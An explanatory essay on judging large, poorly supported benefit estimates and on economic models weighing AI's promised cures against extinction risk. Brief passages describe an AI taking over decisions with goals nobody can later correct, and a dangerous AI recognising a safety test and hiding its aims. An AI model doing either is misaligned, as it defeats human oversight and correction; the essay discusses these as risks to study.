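*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) proposed a way to judge large but poorly supported estimates. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it and asked Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, to write up the mathematics.

Karnofsky begins by comparing a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70. This adjustment is called shrinkage, and it moves an estimate further toward the prior the less reliable the estimate is.

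To apply the idea to charities, Karnofsky assumes that the values of the actions open to a person follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a standard error of s. When both the prior and the error are normal, Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance:

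adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

A mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets the error equal to X. The adjusted value is then X / (1 + X²). The last column below shows the adjusted value if the error is always 3 instead.

| Estimate (X) | Weight on the estimate if the error is X | Adjusted value if the error is X | Adjusted value if the error is 3 |
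|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 100 |

When the error grows with the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5 and then falls, so beyond that point a larger promise makes the action look worse. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common reply to skeptics that even a 99.99% chance of being wrong leaves a 0.01% chance of being right. At X = 1,000,000, that reasoning gives a value of at least 100 while the formula gives one millionth, so a discount that sounds very cautious can still be far too small.

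More evidence reduces the shrinkage. Karnofsky's follow-up, *Maximizing Cost-effectiveness via Critical Inquiry*, considers several independent, equally rough estimates that all equal X. If X is 10, one estimate gives an adjusted value of 0.1, four give about 0.4, and 25 give 2. He concludes that when information is poor, donors should spend their effort checking a claim from different angles rather than looking for a more impressive one.

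The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment that this is an argument against calculating expected value from unadjusted guesses, not against maximising expected value. Amodei, commenting on the same post, thought the formula was useful for showing that rough estimates mislead, but too hard to apply precisely. He also found a "dangerously seductive quality" in the language of expected values, because people forget their doubts once they have written down a number.

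### What the result depends on

The reversal in Karnofsky's model comes from two assumptions, one of which is that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. With a fixed error, as in the last column of the table, a larger estimate always has a larger adjusted value. Karnofsky defends his assumption by saying that rough estimates of different sizes are about equally likely to be worthless. That is plausible for a figure someone gets by multiplying several guesses, but much less so for a clinical trial's result, where the error depends mainly on how many patients took part. A commenter also objected that the prior already reflects our suspicion of high claims, so enlarging the error for the same reason counts it twice.

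The other assumption is that the prior has thin tails, meaning that it gives extreme values almost no probability. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an action worth 10 or more is about one in 10^23. Another commenter calculated that such a prior would have given the eradication of smallpox a probability below one in 10^100. Anyone who held that prior would have had to conclude that the eradication was a hoax. The futurists' record suggests that about 3% of bold predictions come true, which is a poor rate but far higher than one in 10^23.

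A prior with thicker tails can remove the reversal. Amodei forecasts that AI will speed up medical progress tenfold. Suppose a reader thinks that a new technology typically leaves the pace unchanged, but could easily make it three times faster or slower. She also thinks his estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If both uncertainties follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, she should give her prior and his forecast equal weight, and her middle estimate is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 times the normal pace. A claim of a hundredfold speed-up would shrink to tenfold. She discounts the larger claim more heavily, but it still leaves her with a higher estimate.

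Karnofsky replied that priors of this kind, called log-normal, also fit his framework. They do, but a larger claim, such as a thousandfold speed-up, then counts for less than a smaller one, such as a tenfold speed-up, only if the larger estimate is uncertain by a much larger factor. Claims about magic or distant galaxies may well be that uncertain, because nobody has any relevant measurements.

The possible benefits of many promised cures don't fit any bell curve. One commenter imagined a charity that says it has a safe, effective HIV vaccine for $20 a dose. A donation would achieve little if the claim is false and an enormous amount if it is true, and anything in between is very unlikely. If the benefit would be 1,000 units and the claim has a 5% chance of being true, the donation's expected value is 50 units, compared with 0.001 on Karnofsky's formula. A reader should therefore use shrinkage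 to ask how reliable an estimate is, but not treat the formula as proof that large benefits are worthless.

### The best of many noisy estimates

Even unbiased estimates mislead people who choose the option with the highest one. Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 100, and each estimate has a standard error of 20. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but the highest of the ten will average about 131. With a hundred projects, it will average about 150. Whoever picks the project that looks best will usually be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

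If all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse makes the winner look too good but doesn't change which project to choose. Unequal reliability can change the choice. Suppose the ten projects are equally good, but the estimates for nine of them have an error of 10 and the estimate for the tenth has an error of 50. The tenth project will rank first about 38% of the time. The same problem is likely to arise when comparing a well-tested vaccine programme with a speculative plan to end ageing.

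Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky recommended a Bayesian adjustment as the solution to the optimizer's curse. If the projects' true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, each estimate should move halfway toward the average. But a donor seldom knows how much either varies, and a wrong guess can lead her to the wrong project. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* suggests a less exact precaution, which is to hesitate more when the reasoning behind an estimate is uncertain, even if the estimate's author has tried to account for that uncertainty.

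The curse also affects readers who never compare projects themselves. If a hundred experts estimate when AI will cure cancer and a newspaper interviews the most optimistic one, its readers see the estimate most likely to be too early. Using the median of all hundred estimates avoids most of this error.

### When the label is a mistake

An argument is a Pascal's mugging when the probability of the payoff is so small or so poorly supported that only the payoff's size makes the gamble attractive. People sometimes misapply the label to any argument with high stakes, even when someone has weighed the evidence and given the claim a 5% or 20% chance. Much smaller probabilities can also justify acting. Homeowners, for example, sensibly buy fire insurance although the yearly chance of a fire is well below 1%.

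A quick test is to reduce the payoff and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a $10 million grant has a 5% chance of producing a cure with $1 billion of benefit. Its expected benefit is $50 million. If the cure's benefit were only a quarter as large, the expected benefit would be $12.5 million, still more than the grant. By contrast, the project in the opening example had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the director could justify funding it only if the benefit was at least $1,000 trillion, roughly twice the world's total wealth.

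People also treat some very small probabilities as ordinary because they have good evidence for them. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likens some causes that have a small chance of a large effect to voting. Suppose a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $100. Her vote then has an expected value of $3,000 to the country. She can check the chance against past elections and polls, whereas Pascal has no evidence to check the mugger's promise against.

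The same standard applies to dangers. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, discusses the journalist Dylan Matthews, who criticised the argument that preventing extinction must come first because 10^54 future people might depend on it. A donation with a one-in-10^17 chance of success would save 10^37 people on average, but at one in 10^64 it would save a ten-billionth of a person. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell such chances apart. Alexander agreed that the argument is shaky but said that people worried about AI generally don't rely on it. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% or 20% chance doesn't need 10^54 future people to take it seriously. A critic who thinks 5% is too high needs evidence, because calling the claim a mugging doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

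A speaker may combine an ordinary claim with an astronomical one, for example by saying that AI will cure cancer and that the survivors' descendants will fill the galaxy. The listener can calculate the value of the cure alone. If that value justifies what the speaker is asking for, she can ignore the claim about the galaxy. Otherwise, she should ask what evidence supports it.

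## Weighing promised benefits against risks

A promised benefit can be credible and still not worth pursuing if the technology behind it might kill a great many people. Economists and philosophers weigh the benefit against that risk by calculating a cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the benefit would still be worth pursuing. Published cutoffs for advanced AI range from about one in 100,000 to 97%. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much a year of life is worth, how large the benefit will be and whose interests count.

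### The same AI on both sides

Charles Jones points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the benefits and dangers of AI are correlated, because an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. A system that understands biology well enough to invent hundreds of drugs could probably help someone design a pathogen. Anyone who assumes this level of ability when estimating the benefits has to assume it when estimating the dangers too.

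Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, tie the benefits even more closely to the risks. They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because requiring human approval for everything would slow the economy to human speed. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control could then follow if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or if they turn out to be wrong later, when nobody can correct them. As an illustration, they give a 50% chance to each of four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and (if they were right at first) nobody can correct them later. The result is a 19% chance of disaster, a 6% chance of abundance, and a 75% chance of neither.

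It is easy to assume by accident that a powerful AI will arrive when estimating its benefits but not its risks, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives very powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If it arrives, she gives a 40% chance to cures for most diseases and a 10% chance to a catastrophe. Overall, the cures then have an 8% chance and the catastrophe 2%. The cures are four times as likely as the catastrophe if both figures assume the AI arrives, or if neither does. But an enthusiast might compare the 40% with the 2%, which makes the cures look twenty times as likely, and a critic might compare the 10% with the 8%, which makes the catastrophe look more likely than the cures.

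AI's harms could arrive sooner than its benefits, even if it is equally capable of producing both. A new drug has to pass trials before it reaches patients, but someone could release a pathogen without a regulator's approval. For this reason, Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly as AI approaches human level, they are more likely to rise than to fall (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). A reader who doubts the promised cures because trials are slow shouldn't assume that the dangers will be equally slow.

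### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones begins with a deliberately simple model. While people run the AI, their consumption grows at a rate g, but each year there is a probability d that it kills everyone. They choose the number of years, T, to run it before switching it off, after which their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

He first needs a value for life. American estimates put a year of life at around $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so he values a year of life, v, at about 6 times yearly consumption. He then tries log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. On this scale a year of life is worth v today and v + gT after T years of growth. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−dT), which gives

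expected value = e^(−dT) × (v + gT)

Another year of running the AI adds g to the value of life, but it puts d × (v + gT) at risk. People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

T = 1/d − v/g

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving. The expected value would rise only from 6 to 6.7, so people would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for an expected gain of about 12%.

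If the yearly risk is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so people should never start. The answer changes at a yearly risk of 1.67%. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, and nobody can measure the danger of an unbuilt machine precisely enough to tell whether it is 1% or 2%.

### What extra wealth and extra years are worth

Log utility makes great wealth unusually attractive because the value of a year of life keeps rising without limit as consumption grows. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. It is 1 for log utility, and many estimates are higher. At 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c on the same scale, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75, but it can never exceed 7. With a yearly risk of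 1%, the best running time drops from 40 years under log utility to 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. At a coefficient of 3, it is 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

In his second model, Jones assumes that the whole danger comes at the moment of launch, and that without AI consumption would grow by 2% a year. These are the cutoffs:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
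|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

All of them come from one formula:

risk cutoff = 1 − (value of the future without the AI ÷ value of the future if the AI succeeds)

At a risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI, about 342 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption. Dividing 325 by 342 gives 0.95, so the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth is about 5%. With infinite consumption, it rises only to 7%.

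In Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5% raises the value of the future to 458 units and the cutoff for acceptable risk to 29%. Someone who is already rich gains little from more goods but a lot from more years of life. Someone this risk-averse should therefore care much more about whether AI will cure diseases than about whether it will bring explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner report that Amodei has put the chance of an AI disaster at roughly 10–25%. In the model, that risk would be far too high for growth alone, but it would be below the cutoff if success also halved the death rate.

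The 29% cutoff is based on the assumption that a successful AI is certain to halve the death rate. If it has only a 20% chance of doing so, and brings rapid growth either way, the cutoff is 11%. The 29% figure also depends on the death rate staying at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years anyway, the cutoff is about 20%.

That second assumption matters even more to people who give great weight to future generations. If AI brings only wealth, they should accept almost no risk, because they have so much to lose. But Jones finds that if AI also halves the death rate, their cutoff rises above 90%, since people in every later generation would live longer too. This result, which he calls a surprise, assumes that nobody will ever halve the death rate by other means. If ordinary medicine would do it in 50 years, the same calculation gives a cutoff of about 22%.

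### Why two similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner use much the same method but reach a far more cautious answer. They assume that successful AI would raise growth to 30% a year, and in their main case they discount the future by 3% a year. With their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, the cutoff is 0.28%. (One passage of the paper misprints it as 0.0028%.)

Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. In their formula, being alive is no better than being dead when consumption falls to a minimum level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, roughly 70 times the figure Jones uses. The last column below shows their cutoffs recalculated with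 his value of 6 years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Published cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Anyone who thinks disaster is 20% likely should still reject the gamble if the cutoff is 8% or 16%, but cutoffs that high don't support the conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe.

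Their case for spending more on safety depends less on this choice. Even with log utility, which makes people most willing to gamble, they calculate that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years, so people would reach each level of consumption about seven years later. The first years would be very hard, but the loss is small compared with a 10% chance of extinction.

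### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of the race to build advanced AI often use. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist regardless. In practice, he considers people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

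His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, they have 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 40 is life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. It is slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. The exact numbers hardly affect the cutoff, which is still 95% if they are replaced with 50 and 1,000. The cutoff depends much more on Bostrom's assumption that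 everyone who survives the launch is certain to get the 1,400 years.

Bostrom has since told critics that he wasn't trying to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy if its assumptions hold. The paper says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, a warning worth taking seriously because the simple model leaves out nearly everything that makes the decision hard.

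### How much the promise contributes

The table keeps the simple model but changes what people get if the launch succeeds. The last column uses Bostrom's method to discount future years of life by 3% a year.

| What survivors get | Cutoff | Cutoff with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise the usual 40 | 77% | 7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
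| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise the usual 40 | 25% | 0.8% |

A 1% chance of living 1,400 years raises life expectancy from 40 years to 53.6 (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40). The model would then justify a one-in-four risk of killing everyone for a benefit that has a 99% chance of never arriving. If the promised lifespan were 350 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 7%. A decision that depends so heavily on the size of an unlikely payoff has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging. With discounting, the same 1% chance justifies a risk of less than 1%.

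A reader who doubts the promise of long life can't just put her prior for it into this table. Much of her doubt may be about whether AI will ever become powerful enough, and an AI too weak to stop ageing is probably also too weak to kill everyone. The model's input is the chance of long life *given* that the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and hasn't killed us. That chance could be much higher than her prior.

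Bostrom also allows for the possibility that a person's thousandth extra year may be worth less to them than their first. To account for this, he uses a typical estimate of risk aversion from health economics, 0.26. Applied to undiscounted years, it still implies that people should accept a 40% risk of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining lifespan. Bostrom says that few people would accept such a bet at a 50% risk, and it seems unlikely that many more would at 40%. Estimates based on ordinary medical choices may be a poor guide to gambles this large.

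Another weakness of the simple model is that it compares superintelligence only with ordinary life and no further progress. People could instead use less dangerous AI. A program that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein doesn't need to set its own goals, run a company or control a power station. Suppose such tools have a 50% chance of eventually giving today's population the same 1,400 years. The future without superintelligence is then worth 720 years on average instead of 40, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 49%. (This ignores people who would die while waiting.) Anyone who uses promised cures to justify building superintelligence therefore has to show that safer tools couldn't provide them.

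Bostrom accepts part of this. He says that if a treatment for ageing were about to cut deaths by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people now alive would live to see it. But he considers this a special case and doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

### Choosing when to launch

Nobody has to choose between launching immediately and never launching. In a second model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Rearranging his formula shows how low the risk should be before anyone launches:

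risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 2.5% for m₀ and 0.07% for m₁. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 10.5%, and people should launch when the risk has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year at that point would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so waiting would also lose about 2% of people in expectation.

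His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

In the model, launching at once is the best choice when safety improves very slowly, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting gains too little to be worthwhile. Waiting a few years is enough when safety improves quickly.

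These waits are probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people die during a delay. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. His 2.5% comes from assuming that everyone faces the same yearly risk of death throughout life, with 40 years left on average. In reality most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With a death rate of 0.76%, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. (That figure would rise during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older.)

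The size of the promised benefit affects how long to wait. If success would extend remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the death rates Bostrom uses imply launching once the risk has fallen to about 6%. Someone who starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.

In later versions, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build such an AI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He sums up his advice for the two stages as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can even be worth hurrying through the first stage to reach it.

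That advice depends on his assumption that researchers will learn quickly from the finished system, and that it can't do serious harm while they study it. It also requires someone to be able to pause. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead for extra testing, but Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months. He lists many ways a wider pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computing power might accumulate during the pause, making progress more sudden when it resumed. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so they can't show that not pausing would be safer.

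### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations. This also ignores some of the wishes of people now alive, many of whom care about what happens to humanity after they die. Haggstrom thinks an average person asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000 would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

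Another critic illustrated the omission by pointing out that in Bostrom's simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certainty that 97% of people die. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But the survivors of that plan could have children, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would have very unequal results. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Bostrom also concedes that adding up years of life leaves out things that matter.

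Jones acknowledges the same limit in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. He says many people would regard the two as different, which could lead to lower cutoffs. His cutoffs and Bostrom's are therefore better read as upper limits for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

An AI that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also keep them alive as prisoners, which could be worse than dying. If a year of such a life is as bad as an ordinary year is good, then in the simple model, each percentage point of probability assigned to this outcome lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by two points. A 10% chance would reduce the cutoff from 97% to 77%.

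The comparison with surgery also fails because a patient consents to her own operation, while the builders of superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including healthy children. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they fear such risks less than most people do. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

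Even a majority might not have the right to expose everyone else to a serious risk of death. Although people dying of a disease haven't consented to a delay either, we normally need someone's permission to put them in danger but not to postpone inventing a cure for them. A government would need a much stronger justification to ban a cure already within reach than to slow a speculative project.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

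A single average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose a successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 2 years left would then have 22, so launching the AI would raise her life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing her instead was below about 91%. For a person with 60 years left, the chance would have to be below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should usually want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it has a reason to launch earlier.

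In Jones's simple model, people with different levels of consumption also disagree about how long to run the AI. With growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and a risk aversion of 2, an average American should want to run it for 4.5 years. Someone with half the average consumption should want 11.5 years, because extra money is worth more to her. Someone with twice the average should want it switched off immediately.

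This argument for haste depends on poor people sharing in the gains. Suppose only one person in ten receives the 1,400 years and everyone else keeps 40. The average is then 176 years, and the simple model gives a cutoff of 77%, even though the cutoff for the other nine people is zero because they would be risking their lives for nothing. A government that cites the poor and the sick to justify the risk should therefore be able to explain, before the launch, how the treatments will reach them and who will pay.

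### Waiting for better information

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent and people expect to learn something in the meantime. According to Jones, Acemoglu and fellow economist Todd Lensman showed that it can be best to delay a technology with large harms and large benefits if some of the harms are irreversible.

In an invented example, a new AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being deadly. The future is worth 80 units without the AI, 100 if it is safe and 0 if it is deadly. Waiting two years for a test reduces the value of a safe launch to 97, because some people die in the meantime.

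| What people do | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | | 80 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait, then launch only if a perfect test finds it safe | 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 80 | 95.3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch anyway | 0.9 × 97 | 87.3 |

Waiting is the best choice if it allows a good test, but it is worse than launching now if it brings no information. Reversibility matters just as much. If people could switch off a harmful AI after losing only 5 of their 80 units, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 75, or 97.5, and they should launch it to learn whether it is harmful.

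Waiting for the test is worthwhile even if it misses some deadly systems, as long as it catches at least about a third of them and never rejects a safe one. Catching that many may be harder than it sounds, since Haggstrom warns that a dangerous AI might recognise the test and hide its aims. The people in charge must also be willing to act on a bad result. When Bostrom includes tests in one of his models, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance.

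### What delay costs people who are ill now

If AI would save lives, delaying it would let some people die. About 62 million people die each year. The strongest possible case against waiting assumes that a successful AI would save all of them from the day of its launch. Postponing the launch by a year would then result in 62 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would be worthwhile, counting only people now alive, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

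A more realistic figure is much smaller. If AI has a 10% chance of preventing half of all deaths soon after its launch, a year's delay would lose about 3 million lives on average. To make up for that loss, the delay needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.04 percentage points. Whether a delay does more harm than good therefore depends on how much safer it makes people. If it doesn't make them safer at all, the 3 million lives are lost for nothing, but lowering the risk by a full percentage point would save 82 million lives on average.

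Delaying AI by a year doesn't always delay treatments by a year. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, better drug candidates from a more powerful AI would still have to wait for trials. Governments could help people who are ill now by paying for more trials and approving good drugs sooner, without making AI any more powerful. They could also let doctors use the drugs that existing AI tools have found while restricting work on more dangerous systems.

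### Precaution on both sides

Many people would use the precautionary principle to decide whether AI's promised benefits justify its risks. The version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version is modest when applied to AI. It would let governments pay for safety research or require tests without proof that AI will cause a catastrophe.

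A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this version gives no guidance, because every option usually carries risks. It would forbid building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, but also forbid stopping, since a ban might deny billions of people a cure and a worldwide system for enforcing it might become a tyranny. Bostrom makes a similar point when he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

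That slogan treats two different outcomes as equal. If nobody builds superintelligence, the people now alive will die at different times over the next century or so, and their children and grandchildren can still decide to build it. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake. The principle is therefore more useful when we ask which mistake people could recover from. That favours waiting over an early launch, even though waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime.

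The same consideration counts against a permanent ban, which could deprive every later generation of the benefits. A pause is easier to correct if the law that creates it sets an expiry date and specifies what evidence would end it early or justify renewing it. For example, a government could require developers to show that independent testers had tried and failed to make the system evade human control. Without such conditions, officials who fear blame for a disaster could extend the pause every year, and patients whose lives AI might save would have no way to show that the evidence had changed enough to end it.
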